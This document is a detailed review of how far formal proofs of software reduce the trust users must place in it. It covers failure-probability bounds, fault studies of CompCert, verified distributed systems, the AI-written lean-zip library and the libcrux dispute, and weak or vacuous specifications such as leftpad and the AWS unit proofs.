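Required failure rates can be extremely low. Rushby explains a well-known figure for aircraft using a fleet of a hundred planes of one type. Each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, so together they fly about $10^7$ hours. If each plane has ten subsystems that could each fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred possible catastrophes. For none of them to be expected in the life of the fleet, each must have a probability of about $10^{-9}$ per hour. Testing can establish failure probabilities down to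 about $10^{-4}$, but Rushby cites a calculation that testing for $10^{-9}$ could take 114,000 years.

He connects proof to failure rates through an idea of Bev Littlewood's, that software may be *possibly perfect*. Perfect software never fails, however long people use it. This is more than being correct, because a program is correct if it meets its requirements, while perfection also needs the requirements to be the right ones. If a *demand* is an occasion on which the system has to act, then

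$$P(\text{fails on a demand}) = P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{fails on a demand} \mid \text{imperfect}) \;\leq\; P(\text{imperfect}).$$

Perfect software adds nothing to the probability of failure, because it never fails. The inequality comes from assuming the worst case, in which imperfect software fails every time. If the guarantee $G$ is "the software never fails in service", the probability of imperfection is $P(\neg G)$, and an assessor can bound it by adding up doubts as before.

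A finished program either is perfect or isn't, so its probability of imperfection needs explaining. Rushby suggests treating it as the share of imperfect programs among all those that comparable teams, using comparable methods, might have written for the same job. Nobody knows this share exactly, so an assessor has to form a belief about it from the evidence, which may include a proof.

### A reliable channel with a possibly perfect backup

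Possible perfection is especially useful when a simple system backs up a complicated one. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, trace their work to the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults, and it was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that someone might reasonably claim its design has no faults.

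Engineers can't multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary systems, or *channels*, to find how often both will fail together, because some demands are harder than others. If one channel fails on a demand, that demand was probably hard, so the other channel is more likely to fail too. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand demands will therefore generally fail together more than once in a million. Experiments with separately developed programs have confirmed that their failures are not independent.

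Multiplication does work if one number is a probability of imperfection. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complicated channel, A, fails on a random demand, and $p_B$ the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The whole system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B that doesn't vary between demands, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this one. Therefore

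$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \leq p_A \times p_B.$$

The result holds only under several conditions. *Developing Confidence in Certain Architectures Through Practical Statistical Reasoning*, a book chapter summarizing the result, first requires that the system have a guaranteed safe state, such as a reactor being shut down. Each channel must be able to bring about that state on its own. The channels must also share almost nothing, since the failure of a shared sensor could disable both. Finally, B must be truly perfect, which takes more than a valid proof, because B can still fail if its specification is flawed.

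The formula also treats $p_A$ and $p_B$ as known, while a real assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be connected. An assessor who sees A fail in testing might wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so begin to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability $C$ that some common cause defeats both channels:

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \leq C + (1 - C) \times P_A \times P_B.$$

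Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's estimates if there is no common cause. They suggest $C = 10^{-5}$, $P_A = 10^{-3}$ and $P_B = 10^{-2}$ as plausible and cautious values. The product $P_A P_B$ is also $10^{-5}$, so the total is about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, or one failure in 50,000 demands. A backup with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being imperfect therefore still makes the system much more reliable.

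But improving the channels further would not help much. With $P_A$ and $P_B$ both at $10^{-4}$, the product falls to $10^{-8}$, but the total stays just above $10^{-5}$ because of $C$. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate common causes with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, with plenty of fuel in its other tanks. The fuel computer that the system rated healthier of the two could not send out its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer used its output only if both fuel computers had failed. The requirements for the fuel computers and the warning computer contained the same mistake about how to judge a fuel computer's health. A proof that each part met its requirements would not have revealed this mistake.

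Assessors who prefer to state how confident they are in each number can use the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which Littlewood and Rushby report from Littlewood and Povyakalo. An assessor who is 95% confident that $p_A$ is below $10^{-4}$, and 90% confident that $p_B$ is too, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below $10^{-8}$. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15% for the same reason as in the bound on $P(\neg G)$, and again the rule doesn't require independence.

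### Where could the numbers come from?

Testers can estimate $p_A$ if they choose each test case as often as it would come up in real use and can tell right answers from wrong ones. A probability of imperfection is harder to estimate, because testing can show that a program is imperfect but not how likely it is to be perfect.

Rushby proposes figures based on his own experience. He ranks mistakes in the formal specification and its assumptions as the greatest danger to a proof, and thinks careful checking could bring their probability down to about $10^{-4}$. He gives a similar figure for gaps in the analysis, such as an unproved step from the verified design to the running code. He suggests $10^{-5}$ or less for a fault in the proof tools that makes them accept a false theorem. These probabilities add up to about $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

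His total leaves out the possibility that people misunderstood what the system should do. He believes such misunderstandings are the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems, but he excludes them because they aren't specific to formal methods and because, for a small safety monitor, such a mistake would undermine the safety argument for the whole system. Excluding them is fair when comparing verified and unverified software, because they would affect both. But an estimate of how likely the system is to fail has to include them.

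Littlewood and Rushby chose a much more cautious $10^{-2}$ for their example, and they admit there is "no experience in assessing probabilities of imperfection". One possible source of evidence is the record of earlier systems of the same kind, which *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses to support claims about a new one. Murray and van Oorschot doubt that this approach is viable, because there is little data to check the estimates against. The difficulty is greater in security, where past failures may be little help in predicting what an attacker looking for a new one will find. For instance, Rushby based his figure for proof tools partly on knowing of no false theorem that had gone on to be used elsewhere, which is weak evidence that a checker would withstand somebody deliberately searching it for faults.

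These objections are strong against a claim of $10^{-4}$, but much weaker against a comparison. To decide whether trust has shrunk, we only need to know that the added assumptions are clearly less doubtful than the code was. In the example, this was still true when the estimate of doubt about the checker was off by a factor of a hundred. When the two are close, rough estimates can't show whether trust has shrunk, and the best available evidence is the record of faults found in verified software.

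### Proofs that change the system

The argument that a proof does no harm by itself assumed that the program stays the same, but Murray and van Oorschot point out that it often changes. Engineers may rewrite code to prove something about it, or restrict how people may use the system so that the proof's assumptions hold. Some of these changes stop real attacks, but others only make the proof easier and leave users with a slower or less convenient system.

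Murray had worked on a proof that seL4 prevents information from leaking between separate parts of a system. The proof assumes that device interrupts, the signals devices send when they need the processor's attention, are turned off. Programs must instead keep checking each device, which is a severe restriction for many systems. Some users might not care about leaks through interrupts and only want to know that seL4 keeps the contents of memory separate, but the theorem gives them no assurance if they turn interrupts on. Murray and van Oorschot wrote that a version that would suit these users may be "hiding inside it", but nobody had proved one at the time.

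A proof can also cover a system that nobody uses. In 2018 Dowling and Paterson analysed WireGuard, a protocol for private network connections, and added an extra message so they could use standard proof techniques. Their proof covers the modified protocol and doesn't establish whether the original was secure or whether the extra message stops any real attack. Changes can even introduce weaknesses that the proof doesn't cover. seL4's developers added a new scheduler, which decides when each part of the system runs, to prevent leaks through stored data, but noted that it might allow leaks through timing.

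Murray and van Oorschot call proofs an "especially brittle form of assurance" because the assumptions are all-or-nothing. If one is false, the theorem can't be used to work out how much of its benefit is left. Changing a single line of code can also invalidate much of the proof. They think it naive to expect every assumption of a large verification to hold in practice, but they don't conclude that such a proof is worthless. They ask whether anyone can measure the remaining benefit. In the finer bound, this means estimating $P(\neg G \mid \neg A_i)$, and neither they nor Rushby offers a way to do it. Some of the benefit remains in any case, because faults that engineers fix while working on a proof stay fixed even if an assumption later turns out to be false.

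Testing also depends on assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot compare proof with *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on many generated inputs and looks for errors. Concluding from this that the program is safe requires assuming that in use it will never reach a state it didn't reach during fuzzing. They consider this assumption extremely unlikely to hold for any substantial program, though they admit that they are relying on intuition. The brittleness of proof is therefore a better reason to check its assumptions than to prefer testing alone.

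### Testing less because there is a proof

A proof might also lead people to test less, because many people take "proved secure" to mean that no attack can succeed. This is a version of the Titanic effect that De Millo and colleagues described. Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although seL4's own website explains that the proofs don't guarantee this. Those pages are evidence that people overstate the proof, but not that engineers test less because of it.

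If engineers relied on a proof instead of testing, the risk could rise considerably. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that thorough testing reduces the doubt about some code from 0.30 to 0.05, that the proof's added assumptions have a total doubt of 0.10, and that the inherited doubt is 0.01. A team that does both has a risk of at most $0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06$. A team that relies on the proof alone can only bound its risk at 0.11. The proof still improves on untested code, but by less than the testing it replaced.

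Rushby argues that engineers should test safety-critical software thoroughly even after comprehensive verification. Tests run the compiled program on a real processor, so they can expose a false assumption about either. He suggests generating some tests automatically from the formal specification. These can show that the machine violates the specification, but their expected answers come from the specification too, so they will repeat any mistake in it. To find those mistakes, somebody who knows what the system is for has to write some tests without consulting the specification.

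## Where have the faults in verified software been found?

Researchers have searched several verified systems for faults and recorded where each one was. A fault may lie in the code that the proof covers, in unverified code beside it, in the specification or the model, or in the tools and runtime beneath. (A *runtime* is the support code that programs in a given language need while they run.)

Whether verification reduces trust or only moves it, most faults should turn up outside the proof, because code with a valid proof can violate the proved guarantee only if an assumption is false. The two sides disagree about the total number of faults. If verification only moves trust, a verified system should have about as many faults as an unverified one, but in different places.

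### Random programs and a verified compiler

CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language. Its developers wrote most of it in Rocq and proved that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C program does, as long as the program does nothing the C standard leaves undefined. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs.

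Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so the Csmith researchers used *differential testing*. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the output. If one compiler's version gave different output from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong. This works only if every test program has a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid the 191 kinds of behaviour that the 1999 C standard leaves undefined, such as signed overflow.

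They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing.

CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. Six wrong-code bugs were in its unverified *front end*, the part that reads C code and works out the types. One affected a function that returned the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. The compiled code returned 0 because CompCert treated a signed comparison as unsigned, and −1 read as an unsigned number is very large.

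Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so the compiler could produce an instruction that doesn't exist. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected such instructions, so the bugs produced no faulty programs. Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's *middle end*, which rearranges the program to make it faster, but reports some there in every other compiler tested. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover some of the type conversions that had gone wrong. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code error.

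### CompCert ten years later

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed everything that CompCert's users still have to trust and identified where faults had been found. None was in the verified parts. Two were in the front end, including a mistake about C's scoping rules that gave an array three cells instead of four.

Most of the faults were in the last stage of compilation, where unverified code expands compound instructions and prints the assembly text. CompCert printed some fused multiply-add instructions with their arguments in the wrong order. An extended version, CompCert-KVX, printed "and" instead of "nand". A faulty test for whether two registers were the same made CompCert generate wrong code for copying memory on four processor families. The wrong code compiled, assembled and linked without warning.

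Csmith could not have found the multiply-add fault, because it doesn't generate floating-point arithmetic and CompCert uses multiply-add instructions only when a programmer explicitly requests them. So the clean result of 2011 applied only to the kinds of program that Csmith generates.

Several specifications were also wrong about which registers an instruction overwrites. These mistakes apparently did no harm, because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But Monniaux and Boulmé point out that somebody could have added a standard optimisation, completed every proof, and still had a compiler that generated wrong code.

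A study of the CompCert compiler found no faults caused by the axioms that connect it to outside code or by Rocq's translation of the compiler into OCaml, although academics have put much effort into removing the need to trust either. The faults it did find had ordinary causes, such as a lack of systematic tests for the printing code and two files that programmers had to keep consistent by hand.

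There can also be a gap between two valid proofs. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified kernel seL4, on why compiling seL4 with CompCert would not give a complete chain of proof. The two projects use different logics, and he cannot be certain that they assume the same meaning for C. He prefers to compile with GCC and check the output against the source.

### Three verified distributed systems

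In a distributed system, several computers have to stay in agreement even when messages get lost or machines crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and the specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and made system calls fail. They found 16 bugs:

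- 11 in the *shim layer*, the mostly unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk;
- 2 in specifications;
- 3 in the verification tools.

The shim-layer bugs mostly came from wrong assumptions about networks and disks. Verdi crashed if a single read from the network returned only part of a request. It also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Chapar applied duplicated packets twice, which could replace newer data with older data. Nine of the eleven bugs made servers crash or hang.

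One of the eleven faults is hard to classify. When one of Verdi's servers fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The crash happened in OCaml code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. Fonseca and colleagues attribute it to the runtime, because the function's logic was correct and the proof did not cover memory use. It would be just as reasonable to call it a fault in verified code that the theorem didn't rule out.

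The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which ran the verifier and read its output. The build program stopped reading after the first message, so it missed a later one reporting that the underlying prover had crashed. After a crash, it would report that any program had passed, even one that asserted "false". The prover did crash, because IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. The prover's logic was not at fault, and a correct kernel would not have helped, because the build program would still have missed the crash message. The developers fixed both bugs.

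Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for mistakes in the *protocols*, the complicated rules that the computers use to agree. They found none, which they attribute to the redundancy of a proof, since a mistake in the code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it.

### A compression library that AI agents wrote and proved

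Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the zlib compression format, in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that for any data $x$ smaller than $2^{30}$ bytes, and any compression level $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x, \ell)) = x.$$

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the programmer Kiran Gopinathan searched it for faults in the spring of 2026 with a Claude agent. He removed the theorems and the documentation first, because he thought the agent might give up early if it knew that the code "had no bugs". The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 executions, and wrote 48 files by hand that imitated known attacks on zlib.

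An examination of lean-zip found no memory faults in the verified code and two faults elsewhere. One was in the archive parser, which had no theorems about it. A ZIP file states the size of each item inside it, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the stated size against the size of the file. A 156-byte file that listed an item of several exabytes therefore crashed the program.

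The other fault was in the Lean runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes of memory. If $n$ is $2^{64}-1$, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program writes past the end of them. This is the same kind of mistake as the overflow in Java's binary search, and it was present in every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A proposed fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote.

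In lean-zip, an attacker could reach the runtime fault through the same unchecked size field, so a single comparison in the parser would have blocked both attacks. The fault would still have been in the runtime that other Lean programs use.

The 105 million executions are weaker evidence for the proofs than they seem. The agent's tools detect crashes and memory errors, not wrong output, so they hardly tested the theorem about compression. Lean also prevents most memory errors even in code with no proofs. An unverified decompressor in another memory-safe language might have done as well, but Gopinathan did not run the same search on one.

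### The dispute over libcrux

In 2026 a dispute arose over libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. Its developer, Cryspen (also called CE Labs), has proved parts of it correct. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) lists thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, and places nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

Some of the nine faults are serious. An encryption scheme needs a new number, a *nonce*, for every message, but hpke-rs produced nonces with a 32-bit counter that could wrap round to zero and repeat them. Depending on the cipher, an attacker could then forge messages or recover their contents. A byte-order mistake caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, reported in February that a mandatory security check in the signature verification code was "dead code" that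 never ran. Cryspen merged fixes for that fault and a related one in March. VulnCheck's public vulnerability record, *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* (2026), confirms several other faults and lists the releases that fixed them.

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first of these reports on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agreed that unverified parts of verified libraries often have bugs, and said that reviewers and testers should concentrate on those parts. He described libcrux as a young library whose guarantees cover only its verified modules.

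His main evidence was HACL\*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of about 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C. If he is right, most of the bugs came from little more than 1% of the code. But he helped develop the library himself, and he gives no exact count.

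Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. The same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* claimed three, all in ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. A week later the firm added another, in the signature scheme ML-DSA. The four are:

- a formula in the specification that rounds with the wrong constant;
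- a missing step in the specification of encryption;
- a lemma which says that certain numbers fit into one bit, when they can need twelve;
- a wrong description of a multiplication instruction on Intel processors, which makes some of the axioms false.

The rounding mistake is easy to check. ML-KEM compresses numbers to $d$ bits and later expands them again. With $q = 3329$, the standard expands $y$ to

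$$\left\lfloor \frac{q\,y + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor,$$

but the specification added 1664 instead of $2^{d-1}$. For $d = 1$ and $y = 0$ it gives 832, when the answer should be 0. Symbolic Software overstates the case by saying that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of $d$ it lists. For $d = 11$ and $y = 0$, both give 0.

The running Rust code uses the right formula and includes the missing step. A proof checker could not have accepted a proof that correct code matches a wrong specification, but Symbolic Software explains that the build instructions set the checker to *admit* the relevant modules, meaning to accept their claims without checking the proofs. The false lemma got through because the build admits slow modules by default. Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that ever turned on the full check, although Cryspen's documentation listed the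 lemma's module as fully verified.

Bhargavan had written that Cryspen verifies its code automatically and that the code must pass verification again before anyone merges a change. Both accounts can be true if the automatic run includes these modules but accepts their proofs without checking them.

Neither side has publicly withdrawn its claim. In his June 2026 revision, Kobeissi still places at least four faults inside Cryspen's verification boundary. Bhargavan made his statement before Symbolic Software had published any of the four. He later told The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories" (quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*), referring to how Cryspen announced the vulnerabilities.

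The disagreement is largely about what "verified" means. Kobeissi is right if it applies to everything described as verified in the documentation. If it applies only to what a machine-checked proof covers, the three ML-KEM faults were outside the verified part and do not contradict Bhargavan's statement. This narrower definition defends formal verification as a method, but it is little help to users, who had only the documentation to learn from which parts were verified. The ML-DSA fault is worse in one respect, because a proof that uses a false axiom is worthless even if a checker accepts it.

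Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented the boundary and whether they ran the proofs automatically. In April he examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the language of its proof checker. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes the result as verification that "covers less than it appears to cover".

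Both firms have an interest in the outcome because Cryspen develops verified cryptography and Symbolic Software offers audits. The technical claims are easier to judge than the firms' motives, since the code is public.

### Did the proofs bring these faults in?

Faults support the strong claim only if they lie in added assumptions. The unverified code in a verified system is mostly an inherited assumption, since every C compiler has a front end and every distributed system has to read from the network. The table separates faults in such code from other faults. It omits the CompCert crashes because Yang and colleagues did not locate the faults behind them.

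| Search | Unverified code beside the proof | Specification, model or proof text | Proof tools or runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues: three distributed systems | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| kirancodes.me: lean-zip | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kobeissi: libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Of these 39 faults, 27 are in the first column, so most of the doubt stayed where it had been. This count is slightly biased in favor of verification, because all three distributed systems had custom-built shim layers, while an ordinary project might have used a networking library that thousands of people had already tested.

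The other twelve faults were in added assumptions, including the Lean runtime, which a compression library in C wouldn't need. These faults did little damage. Only the Lean overflow was in software that users run. The PowerPC mistakes produced code that the assembler rejected, and the remaining nine faults didn't change the running programs.

Faults in specifications can still do harm. HACL\*'s developers had to change code as well as proofs when they corrected its specifications. Fonseca and colleagues altered seven lines of IronFleet so that it would carry out duplicated requests twice, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their specification had never been meant to exclude this. A specification that allows such behaviour can do no harm for years, until someone introduces a bug that verification then misses.

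### Comparisons with unverified software

To find out whether verification reduces the total trust required, someone has to search verified and unverified software for faults in the same way. The Csmith study comes closest, because it tested eleven compilers with one tool. It found middle-end bugs in all ten unverified compilers, so an unverified middle end was almost certain to have them. Csmith found no bugs in the middle end of CompCert, the verified compiler, and the mistakes in CompCert's processor model produced no silent errors. Verification therefore seems to have reduced the trust required in CompCert's middle end.

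But CompCert is easier to get right than GCC or LLVM because it performs fewer optimisations. Testing also removed many errors from LLVM without any proof. Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of the compiler, whose developers were fixing the bugs that Csmith found. The rate of wrong-code errors was 0.2% in version 1.9, peaked at 7.5% in version 2.4, and fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8.

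Monniaux and Boulmé write that people have found "many orders of magnitude" fewer bugs in CompCert than in the usual compilers. This comparison counts only known bugs, and GCC and LLVM have far more code and far more users to report bugs. The count therefore exaggerates the difference, though the true difference is probably still large.

Fonseca and colleagues looked at 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified distributed systems. They found twelve in the protocols, compared with none in the protocols of the verified systems. They decline to compare the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are mature products with many more features, and because they took those bugs from public reports instead of searching for them. These differences also weaken the comparison of protocol bugs.

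Those twelve are also only 2% of the 555. Another 390, or 70%, were in storage and management tools, most of which the verified prototypes didn't have. If the proportions are typical, a perfect proof of the protocol would prevent about one reported bug in fifty, though a protocol bug may do more harm than most. This suggests that a proof can remove nearly all the doubt about the code it covers and still make little difference to the whole system, which supports neither side of the dispute.

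The amount of searching also varied, from 19 hours for lean-zip to six CPU-years for CompCert. Kobeissi's firm spent months on a single vendor and by March had counted sixteen bugs (Symbolic Software, 2026). Because of one of them, a client for secure web connections never checked the server's certificate. Nobody knows how many bugs the same effort would have found in an unverified library of the same age. Where people look also affects which faults they find. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications, and warn that their results may under-represent faults in the rest of the trusted base.

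None of these studies is a controlled trial. Such a trial would give several teams the same task and budget, ask half to prove their programs correct and half to spend the money on testing and review, and then have the same people attack all the programs without knowing which had been proved. Gopinathan took one of these steps by hiding the theorems from the agent. Without the others, skilled teams, small programs and clear requirements could account for part of the apparent effect of proof.

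## Is a specification easier to trust than code?

With the invented numbers used earlier, whether a proof reduced the risk depended mostly on whether the specification was more trustworthy than the code.

A specification is often easier to trust than code because it only has to describe the result. For a sorting program, it requires that the output be in order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The specification is the same whether the program uses a slow method of ten lines or a fast one of several hundred. The tricks that make a program fast are a common source of bugs, and a reader of the specification doesn't have to follow them.

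The most extreme size comparison comes from mathematics. Flyspeck, Thomas Hales's project to check his proof of the Kepler conjecture, needed about 450,000 lines of proof script for the main text alone. Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* prints the formal statement of the conjecture in six lines and the definition of a sphere packing in three.

The gain is smaller for software. Alastair F. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code, 4,000 lines of formal definitions for the languages it translates between, and 32,000 lines of proof. Nobody has to read the proof, but someone still has to read the definitions, which are two-thirds as long as the compiler.

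For a very short function, the specification can be longer than the code. One function in aws-c-common, a C library from Amazon Web Services (AWS), returns the first node of a linked list by following a pointer. *Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives it a specification of about twenty lines, which has to set up an arbitrary list, exclude the empty one and check that the function changed nothing. Donaldson disagrees with the claim in Hall's well-known article that the mathematics of specification is easy. He has found writing specifications harder than that.

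### Too weak: leftpad

Leftpad is a function that adds a chosen character to the left of a piece of text until it reaches a given width. The writer behind Computer Things runs a project that collects formally verified versions of it. In 2025 another writer pointed out that most of these "provably correct" programs give the wrong result for some text. For example, the Lean version counts a Hebrew letter with three attached marks as four characters. The letter and its marks take up only one place on the screen, so when the program pads them with dashes, it adds three too few.

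The proofs are valid. With $c$ for the padding character, $n$ for the width and $s$ for the text, they establish

$$\mathrm{len}(\mathrm{leftpad}(c, n, s)) = \max(n, \mathrm{len}(s)),$$

where $\mathrm{len}$ is whatever the programming language counts as length. Users want the text to line up on the screen, and length is only a rough stand-in for that.

Computer Things gives several reasons why people leave a stronger property unproved, including that they meant the code for a different use or overlooked the property. Alignment would be hard to prove because the proof would have to deal with Unicode, the standard for representing the world's writing, whose core specification is 1,243 pages long. Alignment is also hard to express, because five vertical bars and five capital M's have the same length, but whether they line up depends on the reader's font. A formal definition of "looks aligned"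 would have to cover fonts and screens, and would probably be much longer than leftpad and harder to check.

Leftpad's specification is easy to read because it leaves out the difficult part. A careful reader can see that it concerns length, but couldn't learn that from the label "provably correct".

### Wrong or missing: FrodoKEM

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes having AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, a part of the programming language Ada that is designed for proof. The agents also wrote the specifications, which a human reviewed. SPARK's proof tool accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check.

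One of the programs was FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. It comes in several sizes, each with an encoding step that packs a few bits of a message into each number in a list. The agent's encoder always packed two bits per number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The smallest size passed its *known-answer tests*, which compare a program's output with published correct results, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

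For FrodoKEM, the agents had proved only that the program was free of run-time errors, such as overflow or reading outside an array. They had proved nothing about what the encoder should compute. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "missing" would be more accurate than "wrong".

The same gap let through a fault in the agent's implementation of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each session key by hashing four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped the second and third. Every proof succeeded, and so did the opening exchange between the two computers, which doesn't use those keys. The first encrypted message failed when the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, which was written separately. Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and exchanged encrypted messages without error.

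Philipp's agents did prove that some programs compute the right results, including the AES cipher and the key-exchange method X25519. He explains that the mathematics is simple enough to model. For every post-quantum scheme and every protocol, they proved only that no run-time errors occur. Both faults were therefore in programs whose specifications would have been hard to write, and the count of 49,280 proved statements does not show this.

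A full specification might not have helped, because people can write the wrong formula, as happened with the rounding constant in libcrux's specification of ML-KEM.

### Vacuous and faulty specifications at AWS

In logic, "if $P$ then $Q$" counts as true whenever $P$ is false. If the assumptions of a theorem contradict each other, the theorem holds for every program, however bad, and a proof checker correctly accepts it. Such a theorem is *vacuous*. It can look impressive because its conclusion doesn't show that the assumptions are impossible to meet.

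AWS engineers verified aws-c-common with a *bounded model checker*, a tool that checks whether any run of a program, up to a chosen size, satisfies the assumptions but violates an assertion. It does this by turning the question into a logical formula and searching for a solution. The engineers wrote 169 *unit proofs*, which together cover more than 20,000 lines of code. Each proof sets up arbitrary inputs, calls one function and asserts what should be true afterwards.

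Priya and colleagues spent a year moving these unit proofs to other tools and looking for mistakes. They found no new bugs in the library, but they found several in the specifications. One unit proof, in simplified form, checked that $c > 0$ only if

$$a < b - 5 \quad\text{and}\quad a \geq b + 5.$$

No numbers satisfy both conditions, so the tool never checked the assertion. AWS had used reports of which lines a proof covers to catch such problems, but the reports did not reveal this one, perhaps for years.

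Another fault was in the rule for a well-formed buffer, a block of memory that records how much it holds and how much it could hold. A buffer with any capacity needs memory, but the rule required memory only if the buffer already held something. It therefore accepted an empty buffer with a recorded capacity of 100 bytes and no memory. The fault had no effect in the original unit proofs because their other assumptions ensured that the memory was there. After Priya and colleagues reported it, AWS reviewed its other unit proofs and found many similar problems.

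A third fault was in a *stub*, a simplified stand-in for a function that other code calls. The stub for deleting a table entry didn't reduce the entry count, which hid an error in the specification of the code that called it.

The code had already been through one round of verification, which had found bugs in it, and few people had examined the specifications as closely. The mistakes in the specifications therefore don't show that they were less trustworthy than the code, and it is fairer to compare them with the code before verification. The study does show that specifications in daily use at a large company can contain mistakes that reviewers miss for years, and that such mistakes can be harmless, since no code bug turned up behind any of them.

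### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program, by comparing it with something else that ought to agree. Donaldson describes doing this for SPIR-V, a language used to send programs to graphics processors. Its rules about loops and branches were ambiguous and in places didn't match what their designers intended. His group and engineers at Google wrote a small formal model of the rules and compared it with the text of the standard, several test suites, an existing validation program and the engineers' own judgement. Whenever two of these disagreed, at least one was wrong, and they corrected it. The work led to simpler rules, which the standard adopted.

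This method can't find a mistake that all the sources share, and it covers only examples up to a certain size. Donaldson's group found no problems in larger examples that hadn't already shown up in small ones, but he notes that some problems might still appear only in larger ones.

Another form of comparison is to run one specification through several tools. The AWS unit proofs were written in C, but some used variables that had never been given a value. The original tool treated such a variable as holding any possible value, while in standard C the program has no defined meaning. Priya and colleagues replaced these variables with explicit requests for an arbitrary value. Other tools, including a fuzzer, could then use many of the same specifications.

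Proving something that should follow from the specification also helps. Anyone trying to prove from the binary search specification that the array stays unchanged would fail and discover the missing clause. Trying to prove that zero expands to zero would have exposed the wrong constant in libcrux. But this finds only faults that somebody thinks to look for, and an expected consequence can itself be weak. For example, lean-zip's theorem that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original would also hold for a compressor that returned every file unchanged.

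A specification can also be too weak to rule out bad programs. The original AWS specification for the function that returns a list's first node required only that the returned node be valid and the list be well formed, so a version that also deleted a node could have passed. Priya and colleagues wrote a stronger specification that rules this out and applies to lists of any length.

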